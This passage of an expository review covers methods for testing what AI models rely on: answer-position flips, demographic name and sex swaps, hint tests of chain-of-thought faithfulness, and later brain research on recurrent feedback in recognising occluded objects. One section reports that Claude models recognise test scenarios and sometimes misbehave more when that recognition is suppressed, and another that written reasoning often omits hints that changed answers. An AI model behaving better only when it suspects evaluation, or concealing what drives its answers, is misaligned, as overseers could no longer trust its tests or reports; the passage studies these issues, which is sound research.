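Each question had several chances to flip, so these rates are higher than a comparison of just two orders would give.

A model can flip without preferring a certain letter. Hanna and Feng checked for such a preference by placing the right answer in each position and measuring how much the accuracy varied. When Llama reasoned before answering, this variation fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, so its preference for particular positions had almost disappeared. It still flipped on 53.3% of the questions, as often as before.

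### Changing a name or the patient's sex

The prompts in a matched pair differ in one detail, such as a patient's sex or an applicant's name. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical questions for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 14.9% of the answers changed. When they instead reworded one sentence of each question without changing its meaning, 14.1% of the answers changed. The two rates differ by about seven questions, so most of the first figure probably reflects sensitivity to any edit rather than reliance on the patient's sex.

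Rewording the prompt serves as a control, like the random patches in the X-ray study. Yang and colleagues change about the same share of the tokens in the rewording as in the edit being tested. A tester should also run the unedited prompt several times, because *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritise emergency patients, notes that replies can vary even with the randomness turned off. That audit also changed the patient's name and sex separately, since changing both together cannot show which one matters.

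The flip rate can hide a bias because it ignores the direction of each change. Suppose rewording changes the advice for 10 of 100 patients, five towards treatment and five away from it. Changing "woman" to "man" also changes the advice for 10 patients, but nine of them towards treatment. Both edits have a flip rate of 10%, but only the second systematically favours one group. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate the average shift in a stated direction. With this measure, they found a clear gender bias in a task of inferring occupations from biographies.

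Many of the changes in individual decisions may come from cases in which the model's output is unstable. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of hiring, found that 72% to 88% of the cases that shifted a lot when the name changed also shifted a lot when only the random seed changed. If the two kinds of shift were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 20%.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models on invented decisions in ten fields, such as lending and hiring. Changing names or other signs of race and sex flipped 2.2% of the decisions, less than the 5% they measured for changes in punctuation or single synonyms. Changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8% overall and 22.6% in finance. They count the effect of prestige as bias, but a report from a bank's top analyst may be better evidence than an anonymous blog. A developer would have to decide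 whether the source's reputation belongs on the list of permitted features.

The low figure for names is limited reassurance because each model was tested on only about 100 such pairs, so even a model with no flips could have a true rate of 3%. The prompts were also short. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, made interview rates differ by up to 12% by race or sex. Simple instructions against bias did not prevent this. Removing the directions for race and sex from the activations usually reduced the difference to less than 1%, which suggests that the models had relied on that information.

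### Inserting a hint and reading the reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty's models gave reasons for their decisions, so a reader might hope to find the influence of a name or a bank's reputation there. A hint makes it possible to check, because the tester knows what changed the answer:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C".
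3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how often its written reasoning gives the hint as a reason.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning gives the hint as a basis for the answer in 60 of them. The admission rate is 30%. If asking again without a hint would have moved 20 answers to that option, only about 180 switches were due to the hint, and the rate is closer to 33%. The tester also needs a strict rule for step 4. Reasoning that mentions the professor but presents C as worked out independently does not count as admitting reliance on the hint.

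Chen and colleagues used hints in this way and reached the conclusion in their title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In a comparison described in *Lie to Me* (2026), three reasoning models were substantially more open about hints than ordinary models, but only when the hints appealed to a tendency to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in responses to ordinary prompts, without hints, and also found that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary models, but not entirely faithful.

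Balepur and colleagues planted cues among the options, such as duplicates, and found that the written reasoning revealed them. A cue as odd as a duplicated option, though, is probably easier to mention than a professor's opinion or an applicant's name. In another check, GPT-5 read the reasoning and correctly identified the option a model had chosen more than 90% of the time. The researchers treat this result as soft evidence. It shows that the reasoning fits the answer, but not that it produced the answer.

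Basu and Chakraborty's results show how little a model's stated reasons can reveal. They used a language model to compare the reasons given before and after 140 decisions flipped. In 20% of cases the reasons were equivalent, although the decisions were opposite. They call the other 80% "reasoned" because the reasons changed along with the decision. But a model that favoured James Smith over Jamal Washington could also give different reasons for each without mentioning their names. Asadi and colleagues' mirages are a more extreme case, because the model's reasoning describes details of an image it never received.

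A tester who can edit a model's written reasoning can check more directly whether the model relies on it. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work that did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stays the same after such a change, it probably did not depend on the part that changed. A hint instead tests whether the reasoning leaves out something else that the model relies on.

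### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A language model may also behave well because the prompt looks like a test. Test scenarios are often slightly implausible, so the model could use signs of artificiality as a shortcut. It would then behave worse in ordinary use, where those signs are missing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has looked for this by suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested.

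The tester first finds directions in the activations that are active when a scenario seems artificial. During the test, the tester weakens activity along those directions with activation steering, a technique related to ablation, and checks whether bad behaviour becomes more common. The prompt stays the same, so it does not have to be perfectly realistic.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes Anthropic's results for that model, which was released in 2025. Representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to elicit blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, so its good behaviour in those cases had depended partly on these representations.

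Anthropic examined the same issue in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperating with harmful instructions and helping with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. According to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic later used internal activations to look for unstated recognition in Claude Mythos, and again studied the effect of suppressing it.

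Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase for Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it does not suspect a test. Or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect it in ordinary use. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to collect harmful requests from real users and check whether the model's suspicion is active there too. If it is, and suppressing it makes the model comply more often, that would support the second explanation.

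Steering can also do general damage, so it needs the same random-direction control as an ablation. A small effect on behaviour is hard to interpret, because the model may still represent the scenario as a test in some other form and behave well for that reason. Thezvi reports that in Anthropic's experiments, steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on whether it recognised them without saying so.

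## How recurrent feedback helps the brain recognise occluded objects

Some of the language models in the last section could infer a missing question from its answer options. People do something similar when they recognise a kingfisher partly hidden by reeds. This ability complicates tests of reliance, because a system that can infer a missing part may lose little accuracy when a tester covers it.

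Suppose a network with feedback connections normally uses the kingfisher's bill, and its margin for the full photograph is 4.0. When the tester covers the bill, the margin first drops to 1.5. Feedback to the network's earlier stages then uses the plumage to fill in the long bill that is probably behind the patch, and the margin rises to 3.5. The drop in margin, D, is therefore 2.5 for the first response but only 0.5 for the final output. A tester who saw only the final output would underestimate how much the network uses a visible bill. Replacing the bill with a sparrow's bill is a better test here, because the network cannot fill in a part that is visibly different.

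Most of the image classifiers described so far pass signals only forward, so any such inference must happen in their later layers. The brain also sends signals back, and researchers have studied how much this helps it recognise occluded objects.

### The ventral visual stream

The ventral visual stream is the series of areas in the brain's cortex that identifies objects. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* explains that activity in IT reflects which object is present, even when the object's position, size, pose or background changes.

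The first wave of signals through these areas, called the feedforward sweep, reaches IT about 80 to 100 ms after an image appears, and the brain has categorised the object by about 150 ms (Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly, 2014, *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*). The stream also has about as many feedback connections as feedforward ones (*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*). Recurrent feedback is any signal that returns to the same or an earlier stage of processing. It can reach the area below within about 10 ms of the first response, which is early enough to affect recognition. Signals from the frontal and parietal areas that direct attention reach the early visual areas later, after 150 ms at the earliest.

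Wyatte and colleagues use a bicycle to explain how feedback could fill in the hidden parts of an object. If only the wheels are visible, the IT neurons that respond to wheels become active. Their feedback activates neurons in earlier areas that respond to things usually found with wheels, such as a frame and handlebars. Those neurons activate the remaining IT neurons that respond to bicycles.

This mechanism is a hypothesis, but there is direct evidence that feedback strengthens weak signals. In one experiment that Wyatte and colleagues review, researchers switched off a motion area in monkeys by cooling it. This area sends feedback to V1, V2 and V3, and all three then responded much more weakly to a moving bar, especially a faint one. In another experiment, magnetic pulses over V1 and V2 made people worse at spotting animals in pictures. The pulses had this effect 90 to 210 ms after the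 picture appeared, when signals had already reached IT, so they may have disrupted feedback, but they could also have disrupted late feedforward signals.

### Images that take longer to solve

If the brain uses feedback when one feedforward sweep is not enough to recognise an object, it should take longer to recognise that object. A team at MIT tested this in 2019 with 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. Some objects were occluded, surrounded by clutter or seen from unusual angles. People and two macaques saw each image for 100 ms and then chose which of two objects it had shown. AlexNet, an early convolutional network with eight layers, did the same task.

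The team measured performance by d′, which is 0 for a viewer who guesses. A viewer who answers "bear" for 84% of the bears and 16% of the other objects has a d′ of about 2. The primates' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's on 266 "challenge" images, but differed from it by no more than 0.4 on 149 "control" images.

The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of the two macaques. For every 10 ms of activity, they trained a linear probe to identify the object. An image's solution time was the moment when the probe became as accurate as the monkeys on that image. The median solution time was 145 ms for challenge images and 115 ms for control images.

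Several controls ruled out the explanation that signals from the challenge images simply arrived later:

- IT began to respond to both kinds of image at almost exactly the same time, with a difference of 0.17 ms.
- V4, which comes before IT, also responded equally quickly to both.
- When the team equalised contrast and other simple properties across the images, a delay of about 24 ms remained.
- The delay was about 28 ms when the monkeys only looked at the images and had no task to do.

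The extra processing must therefore happen after the first signals reach IT. Feedback is the simplest explanation, but the recordings do not show where it comes from. The delay is long enough for at least two more processing stages, which could be in IT itself, in earlier areas or in the prefrontal cortex.

The results also apply more to difficult images in general than to occluded ones in particular. The presence of an occluder predicted solution times only weakly, while the gap between the monkeys' d′ and AlexNet's predicted them better, with a rank correlation of 0.44.

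The team also used the activations of several networks to predict the activity in IT. AlexNet explained about 44% of the predictable variation between 90 and 110 ms, but less than 20% later. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better than eight-layer networks did, by about 6 percentage points. CORnet, a recurrent network with only four stages, also did better. This suggests that extra layers can partly substitute for the brain's feedback, but it is weak evidence that the two work in the same way, because systems can have similar activity without sharing a mechanism.

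### Interrupting vision with a mask

To test whether later processing is necessary, researchers use backward masking: they show a noise pattern just after the image. The usual explanation is that feedback about the image returns to the early visual areas while they are already processing the mask, so the two signals no longer match. The feedforward sweep has passed by then and should be mostly intact. In the kingfisher example, masking would ideally keep the margin at its initial 1.5 instead of letting it reach 3.5.

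The MIT team masked images after 34 to 267 ms. When the monkeys had seen an image for 67 ms, their d′ was 0.81 lower for challenge images than for control images. After 267 ms there was no measurable difference.

*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2018) tested how people and neural networks recognise partly visible objects. People could recognise objects when less than 15% was visible, but a mask largely prevented this. Recordings inside patients' brains showed delayed responses to partial objects, and the length of the delay correlated with the effect of the mask. Feedforward networks did poorly on the partial objects, but adding recurrent connections that let the activity settle into stored patterns restored their performance. The researchers argue only that recurrence is a plausible explanation. This caution is appropriate because the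 added connections also gave the network more processing steps.

In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) showed people objects behind visible occluders. Fifteen people saw a camel, deer, car or motorcycle for 34 ms while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. Black circles covered none, 60% or 80% of the object. Images of uncovered objects also contained black circles, placed away from the object, so the circles' presence alone could not explain the results. In half the trials, a mask followed 17 ms after the image.

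The researchers trained classifiers to tell the objects apart from the MEG signals:

| | Object uncovered | 60% covered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects first distinguishable | 79 ms | 123 ms |
| Objects most distinguishable | 139 ms | 199 ms |
| With a mask | No significant change | Never significantly distinguishable |

Similarly, the mask lowered people's accuracy only when objects were covered. When 80% of an object was covered, the MEG signals did not distinguish the objects even without a mask, although people still did better than chance. The recordings can therefore miss information that the brain uses.

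In an older theory of masking that doesn't involve feedback, the mask's signals travel through a faster channel and catch up with those of the image. Rajaei and colleagues argue against this theory because the mask should then have disrupted recognition of uncovered objects too. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive. An uncovered object provides more evidence than the viewer needs, so a mask could weaken the signals from covered and uncovered objects equally and still cause errors only for the covered ones.

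Their comparison of networks has a similar limit. AlexNet matched people on uncovered objects but not on covered ones, whereas a recurrent network matched them on both, using 13 recurrent steps at 60% occlusion and 43 at 80%. But the researchers built the recurrent network by folding a 152-layer feedforward network into a loop, so its success could be due to the amount of processing rather than to recurrence. They acknowledge that a much deeper feedforward network might do as well.

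### Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex

Masks and recordings cannot show which connections matter. The closest counterpart to ablating part of a network is silencing a brain area and measuring the effect on recognition. One candidate for silencing was the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, in the frontal lobe. *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex* reports that neurons there responded more strongly to occluded shapes than to whole ones, while V4 neurons did the opposite. Many V4 neurons also had a second burst of activity after the prefrontal response had begun, and this burst distinguished occluded shapes better than the first. The timing fits feedback from the prefrontal cortex to V4, but cannot establish that the prefrontal response caused the second burst.

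In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (2021), Kar and DiCarlo, both members of the 2019 team, tested this by using a drug to partly silence the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex in monkeys. In MIT's account of the study, Kar says that the monkeys' behaviour and IT activity both deteriorated, and more so for the images that feedforward networks had solved poorly in 2019 and that had taken longer to solve in IT. The paper reports that with the area silenced, the monkeys' IT activity and behaviour became more like those of feedforward models.

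This is causal evidence that the prefrontal cortex helps with such images. The smaller effect on other images makes general damage a less likely explanation, although almost any impairment could affect difficult images more. The experiment does not show what information the area sends back or by which route. As with zero ablation, some of the effect could be spoofing, because the drug may lower the area's activity to an abnormal level.

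Rajaei and colleagues instead attribute most of the delay in their experiment to local feedback within the visual areas, because feedback from the prefrontal cortex mainly arrives after 200 ms. The two findings are compatible if different images need different kinds of feedback. Rajaei and colleagues used simple scenes, and they accept that objects on natural backgrounds might need longer-range feedback.

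### Whether more layers can replace feedback

Experimenters can disable just the feedforward or just the recurrent connections in an artificial network, but they cannot easily do this in the brain because most neurons have both. *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* (Ernst, Burwick and Triesch, 2021) found that recurrent networks recognised occluded objects better than feedforward networks with a similar number of weights. But the recurrent networks had only two hidden layers and the deepest feedforward network had four, so the result might not hold for deeper networks.

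In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) compared 23 network architectures, some much deeper than others. Each image showed two items (T-shirts, pullovers, bags or ankle boots), and the one in front hid 50% to 75% of the other. In the main task, the network had to name both.

To compare layers with repeated steps, they used computational depth, the largest number of successive transformations that an input passes through before the output. Each transformation consists of a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear step. For a feedforward network the depth is the number of layers. For an ordinary recurrent network it is

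depth = number of layers + number of recurrent iterations.

A recurrent network's depth is its number of layers plus its number of iterations, because each transformation moves a signal either up a layer or forward in time. One with four layers and four iterations therefore has a depth of 8, the same as a feedforward network with eight layers.

The standard recurrent networks did better than feedforward networks with the same number of layers. Their extra weights don't explain this, because a recurrent network that ran for only one step did worse than all the feedforward networks, and running a network for five steps instead of two improved it without adding weights. Accuracy depended only weakly on the number of weights but rose strongly with computational depth, up to a depth of about eight.

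A feedforward network with 12 convolutional layers did better than most of the recurrent networks and almost as well as the best one, which ran for ten steps. The 12-layer network also had four times as many units per layer as the basic feedforward network, but the extra units probably explain only part of its success, because doubling the units without adding layers helped only somewhat.

The researchers also made some of the deep network's layers share weights, as the steps of a recurrent network do. This made the network slightly worse, so repeating the same computation seems to have no special advantage for occlusion. But recurrent networks did far better than feedforward ones with the same number of weights, so the advantage of recurrence is that it needs fewer weights. That may matter more for a brain, which has a limited number of areas, than for a developer who can add layers.

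### Explaining away the occluder

The study's other main result concerns how a network can use the object in front. In probability theory, explaining away means that finding one cause of an observation makes other causes less necessary to explain it. For example, suppose an object is equally likely to be a bag or a pullover, and no handle is visible. If 95% of uncovered bags show a handle, the chance that the object is a bag falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or about 5%. But if a boot covers the place where the handle would be, the missing handle is no longer evidence against a bag, and the chance returns to 50%.

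Kang, Midler and colleagues trained some networks to name only the hidden object and others to name the front object first, then the hidden one. Almost all the recurrent networks were better at naming the hidden object when they had to name the front one first. Feedforward networks were slightly worse at this when they had to name both objects, which they did at once. Naming the hidden object first did not help recurrent networks name the front one, so the benefit did not come simply from having two labels to learn from.

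Even when computational depth was the same, networks recognised the hidden object better if they named the front object first rather than second. The researchers found the same effect with a version of CORnet, using realistic images of three-dimensional objects in which 30% to 50% of the rear object was hidden. The difference shrank when the network ran for more steps but remained significant.

In a test similar to activation patching, they then let the network process an image for one step and replaced its internal state with the state from another image. The second image had the same rear object, but its front object was either different or at a different angle. The swap significantly lowered accuracy on the rear object, especially when it affected the early layers, but hardly changed accuracy on the front one. This is good evidence that the network uses the state from its first step to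 recognise the rear object. However, the changed front object may also have exposed different parts of the rear one, so wrong information about the front object may not explain the whole drop.

Feedforward networks could do the same when the researchers set the order in which they identified the objects. In one version, the networks identified the front object at a middle layer and the hidden object at a later one. In another, they identified the hidden object at the same depth as before, and the front object after it. The first version was better at identifying the hidden object in all three architectures tested. Explaining away therefore depends on processing the occluder first, which is natural for a recurrent network but possible without feedback.

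The team also built a network that restores the hidden object. Over five steps, it generates a picture of its current guess and uses this picture to improve the guess. A classifier trained only on whole objects lost about 20% in accuracy on occluded ones. With the restored pictures, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on occluded objects. If a tester covered part of an object shown to this combined system, D for that part might be small even if the classifier relies heavily on it.

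Networks trained with occluded images and networks trained without them had very similar activations for whole objects but clearly different ones for occluded objects. Similar activations for whole objects therefore do not show that two networks will respond the same way when part of an object is covered.

### Explaining away in people

The researchers could not make the same comparison with people, because someone who only has to name the hidden object may still identify the one in front. Instead, they showed each person a single object for 500 ms, followed almost immediately by two overlapping objects for 400 ms. The front object covered 70% to 90% of the one behind. The person then chose which of two objects had been behind.

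In some trials the first object was the one that would appear in front, and in others it was random. People were right 76.5% of the time after seeing the front object and 72.5% after seeing a random one. They also answered faster after seeing the front object, in 0.935 seconds on average instead of 0.974. The improvement appeared at low, medium and high levels of occlusion.

Kang, Midler and colleagues argue that ordinary priming, in which seeing an object makes people quicker to recognise it again, would not explain this result, because it would bias people towards the front object, which was the wrong answer. But every trial had a preview, so the difference could partly come from random objects distracting people. Only 41 of the 182 participants passed the quality checks, which makes it less certain that the result applies to people in general. The experiment also cannot show that the brain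 uses feedback to explain away occluders, because the deep networks could do so without it.

### Comparing people with networks on covered images

Viewing time and masks can greatly change human accuracy on difficult images, so any claim that people recognise covered objects better than a network should specify both. The 200 ms viewing time and noise mask in Burgert and colleagues' experiment probably left time for some feedback. Longer viewing also lets people look again, because the eyes usually move every 200 to 250 ms.

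A tester can show one group of people each image briefly with a mask, and another group the same images for longer without a mask. The difference between the two groups' results estimates how much the extra viewing and processing help. If the network is recurrent, the tester can also record its answer after the first step and after the last. A feedforward network gives only one answer, which the tester should compare with both groups' results.

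The tester should also separate images with a visible occluder from images in which part of the object has been deleted and replaced with the background. Only an occluder shows where information is missing and why. Rajaei and colleagues cite earlier work by Johnson and Olshausen in which people's accuracy, response times and brain activity differed between the two kinds of image. They also compare their own delay of about 60 ms for occluded objects with about 100 ms in Tang's work on deleted parts. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that deletion may be harder for the brain.

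Of the replacements described earlier, a grey square over a kingfisher's bill is a visible occluder, while a generated filling may make the bird look as if it has no bill. The tester should report results for these two kinds of edit separately. People and the network should see the same edited images, as well as control images with the grey square beside the bird, as in Rajaei's experiment.

If the square always has the same shape and position, people may learn to discount it during the test, just as the preview seems to have helped them discount the front object. The network does not learn during the test, so any improvement in people's accuracy would make the comparison unfair. The tester can reduce this learning by varying the occluders and mixing the conditions in random order.

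## Where the comparison with the brain fails for large models

The experiments on feedback show that the brain needs it to recognise some occluded objects. Most image classifiers have no feedback, so one could argue that a classifier that recognises an occluded object must be relying on a shortcut, such as the background. If this argument were right, developers could infer from a network's design that it relies on unintended features, without testing it.

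The argument assumes that only feedback can do this job, that a network which does it another way also uses other features, and that any feature people don't use is a shortcut. All three could be false even if everything in the last section is true.

In one example that does fit the argument, Konkle and Alvarez added feedback to AlexNet (*Cognitive Steering in Deep Neural Networks via Long-Range Modulatory Feedback Connections*). Their network processes each image twice, and on the second pass the later layers' first responses strengthen or weaken activity in earlier layers. It classified a photograph of a ringlet, an insect, among leaves as "fig" on the first pass, mostly because of the leaves, and as "ringlet" on the second.

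The second pass was also more accurate on average. But the first pass alone did slightly better than an ordinary AlexNet trained in the same way, so the extra connections also changed what the network learned. They also added weights, which may explain part of the gain. The networks' predictions of activity in monkey IT cortex followed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.358 for a standard AlexNet, 0.393 for the first pass and 0.400 for the second, so most of the improvement was present before any feedback.

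### Size and recurrence on the same images

The MIT team and Kang, Midler and colleagues found that extra layers can partly replace feedback. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested this on a wider range of difficult images. They took 80 pictures of objects from eight categories, such as cats, buses and fire hydrants, and made them harder to recognise in 16 ways. Twelve covered or deleted 40% or 80% of the object. The other four added clutter behind it or scrambled its coarse or fine detail.

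The researchers had 218 participants after excluding 13 for low accuracy. Each image appeared for 50 ms, followed by a noise mask in half the trials. The mask significantly lowered accuracy only for the harder manipulations, which suggests that recognizing those images requires recurrent processing.

Nine of the 15 networks had recurrent connections, and the other six were purely feedforward. The researchers gave some of the feedforward networks extra layers so that they had about as many weights as the recurrent ones.

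Larger networks were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69 between accuracy and the number of weights, and of 0.75 on the harder manipulations. After the researchers controlled for size, recurrence made no significant difference. VGG16, a large feedforward network, performed best. Its pattern of accuracy across the manipulations was also the closest to people's, with a correlation of 0.85. This correlation rose with network size, whether or not the network was recurrent.

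The researchers then compared the mistakes of people and networks by counting how often each confused one category with another. Larger recurrent networks matched human confusions less well than smaller ones (the correlation between size and match was −0.84), while the feedforward networks showed no such decline. Recurrence therefore did not make the networks' mistakes more like people's, and may have made them less so.

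The result for mistakes is less certain than the result for accuracy. It is based on nine recurrent networks from two families, and even two halves of the human data correlated at only 0.52. The recurrent networks matched people better without a mask (0.30) than with one (0.15), while the feedforward networks' match fell less, from 0.36 to 0.30. This fits the idea that recurrence imitates something the mask disrupts, although the difference may be noise.

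Counting size in weights also favours the feedforward networks. Maniquet and colleagues point out that recurrence adds computation without adding units, so it helps if size means the number of units. Their largest network had 110 million weights, and none of their networks was a transformer, so applying the result to today's large models is an extrapolation. Still, if the network that does best on images that seem to need feedback in people has no feedback, a lack of feedback is poor evidence that a network cannot do well on such images.

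### Better classifiers and the monkey's visual cortex

A feedforward network might recognise occluded objects using features that people ignore. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the most accurate networks increasingly use different features from people.

Part of their evidence comes from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares networks with brain recordings. For each recorded neuron, the benchmark fits a weighted sum of one layer's activations to the neuron's responses to some images, then tests the prediction on other images. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, better classifiers also predicted the IT cortex better, and the best explained about half of the variation. Above 70%, the predictions got worse as accuracy rose. (The network at the turning point was a recurrent one, which is mild evidence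 that recurrence helps with this task.)

Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in hundreds of networks from a standard software library. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies ImageNet photographs more accurately than people do, predicted IT activity no better than a small network from 2019. The number of layers, number of weights, training data and choice between transformer and convolutional layers each failed to explain why some of the more accurate networks predicted IT activity better than others. This is also evidence against attributing the poor predictions to one part of the design, such as a lack of feedback.

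The trend lines follow the best brain predictions at each level of accuracy, so they don't describe the average network. The library's networks also differ in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this by training over 600 networks themselves while varying architecture, size and data. They scored each network from 0 to 1 on how well it predicted brain activity, and separately on how closely its confusions between objects matched those of primates. They fitted these curves:

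brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The brain score levels off at 0.48. The behaviour score keeps rising towards a perfect match, but halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

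CORnet, the recurrent network, led when training data were scarce, but its lead faded with more data. Vision transformers started behind the other networks and ended at about the same level.

Differences in training data may explain why some results show a plateau and others a decline. Linsley's library includes networks trained on huge internet datasets, while Gokce and Schrimpf mostly used ImageNet and a dataset of similar size. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) supports this explanation, since it found that networks trained on richer data matched monkey V4 and IT less well than networks trained only on ImageNet.

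*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports the opposite trend. Models that performed better also matched the brain better, and the correlation was stronger for language models (0.89) than for vision models. Some of the apparent benefit of size in language models may be an artefact, because larger models have more activations, and a weighted sum of more activations can fit brain data more closely even before training. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study that controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. With this control, the benefit of size shrank and in some cases reversed.

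The scores may also be too coarse to settle the question. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that models that differ in many ways get similar scores, and asks whether the usual measures can tell which models are more brain-like.

The larger problem for a tester is that these scores measure encoding rather than reliance. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle show how much the two can differ. They predicted activity in a face-selective area of one person's brain from a single layer of AlexNet, fitting the weighted sum in two ways. Both fits predicted new responses about equally well. For each fit, they then ablated the 1% of units with the largest weights and measured which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes AlexNet recognised less well. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. A tester with only the prediction scores would have treated the two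 sets of units as equally good counterparts of the face area, although AlexNet used them for different things.

### Maps that people draw

Linsley and colleagues also compared the regions that people and networks use, which is closer to the question of reliance. They used a method described in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022). One of two players sees a whole photograph and marks the parts that matter most for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and the other player tries to name the object as quickly as possible.

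Two people play Clicktionary, while in ClickMe one person plays with the neural network VGG16. Each pixel's value in the final map is the share of players who marked it. Clicktionary produced maps for 200 ImageNet photographs and ClickMe for 196,499.

Fel and colleagues used gradient maps for the networks. For each photograph, they calculated the rank correlation between the human map and the network's map. They then divided the average correlation by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. An average correlation of 0.25, for example, gives a score of 0.25/0.66, or 38%.

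DenseNet121 had that score, the best among 84 networks. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 22%. People mostly marked the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the surroundings. Scores also declined among the most accurate networks when they were compared with the Clicktionary maps. In Linsley's later comparison, a ResNet50 trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to its input matched people most closely, and more accurate networks again matched them less well.

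A network can score fairly high by concentrating on the middle of the image. As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged all the human maps into a single map, which was brightest in the centre, and used it for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this map.

Human maps are also smooth while gradient maps are grainy, which may lower the correlation even if both highlight the same object. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of smoothness in a related comparison of models' attention with where people looked. Blurring the models' maps raised every score by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points but did not change the models' ranking. If the same holds for gradient maps, the ranking of networks is more reliable than the percentages.

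Different network designs may need different ways of computing the network's map, which makes comparisons harder. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) used ClickMe to test a classifier built on top of a pretrained image encoder. Gradients through the encoder could have dominated an ordinary map, so the researchers computed the map differently.

The human maps record what people choose to mark when helping a partner, which may differ from what they use to recognise the object themselves. In ClickMe, players may also have learned which parts VGG16 responds to.

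Comparing errors doesn't require maps. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) gave people and networks images with several kinds of distortion. One person's mistakes predicted another person's responses better than they predicted almost any network's. The paper concludes that people share more features with each other than with networks, which fits the evidence from the maps. But it doesn't identify those features or show that the networks' features are shortcuts.

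### Training a network to use the regions people mark

If a lack of feedback were the reason for these differences, training alone should not remove them. Fel and colleagues tried to do this with harmonised training, which penalises a network when its gradient map differs from the human map. The loss is

λ₁ Σ_i ‖[z(P_i(g))]⁺ − [z(P_i(φ))]⁺‖ + E + λ₂ Σ_j θ_j².

Here g is the network's map, φ is the human map, and P_i makes the i-th of several increasingly coarse copies of a map. The function z rescales each copy to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to 0. The penalty therefore depends on the most important regions and not on the map's overall strength. E is the ordinary classification error, the θ_j are the network's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

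Suppose a photograph has four equal regions: a kingfisher, a branch, a river and a watermark. People mark only the kingfisher, while the network's gradient is large only for the watermark. After rescaling, each map has a value of 1.73 in the region it highlights and −0.58 in the other three, and the negative values then become 0. The difference between the two maps at this scale is √(1.73² + 1.73²) = 2.45. It would be 0 if the network's gradient were large only for the kingfisher.

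Harmonised training raised a vision transformer's score on the ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet by about 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly. The transformer's architecture did not change, so a network's maps can become much more human-like without the addition of feedback connections.

The training directly changes the gradients that the score measures, so a network might learn to produce a good map while still relying on the watermark. Fel and colleagues have some independent evidence against this. They showed 199 people photographs in which only part of the important region was visible, from 1% to 100%, and gave them 550 ms to decide whether each contained an animal. The amount of the region that harmonised networks needed was closer to the amount people needed, although the researchers had not trained them for this. Linsley and colleagues also report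 that harmonised networks predict IT activity better.

So the training probably changed more than the maps. How well it would work for much larger models is an open question, and Fel and colleagues suggest that a model like CLIP may need more human maps. They also warn that part of the original difference may come from networks exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. If so, the data would be causing that part, and adding feedback to the network would not remove it.

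### Attention, written reasoning and looped layers

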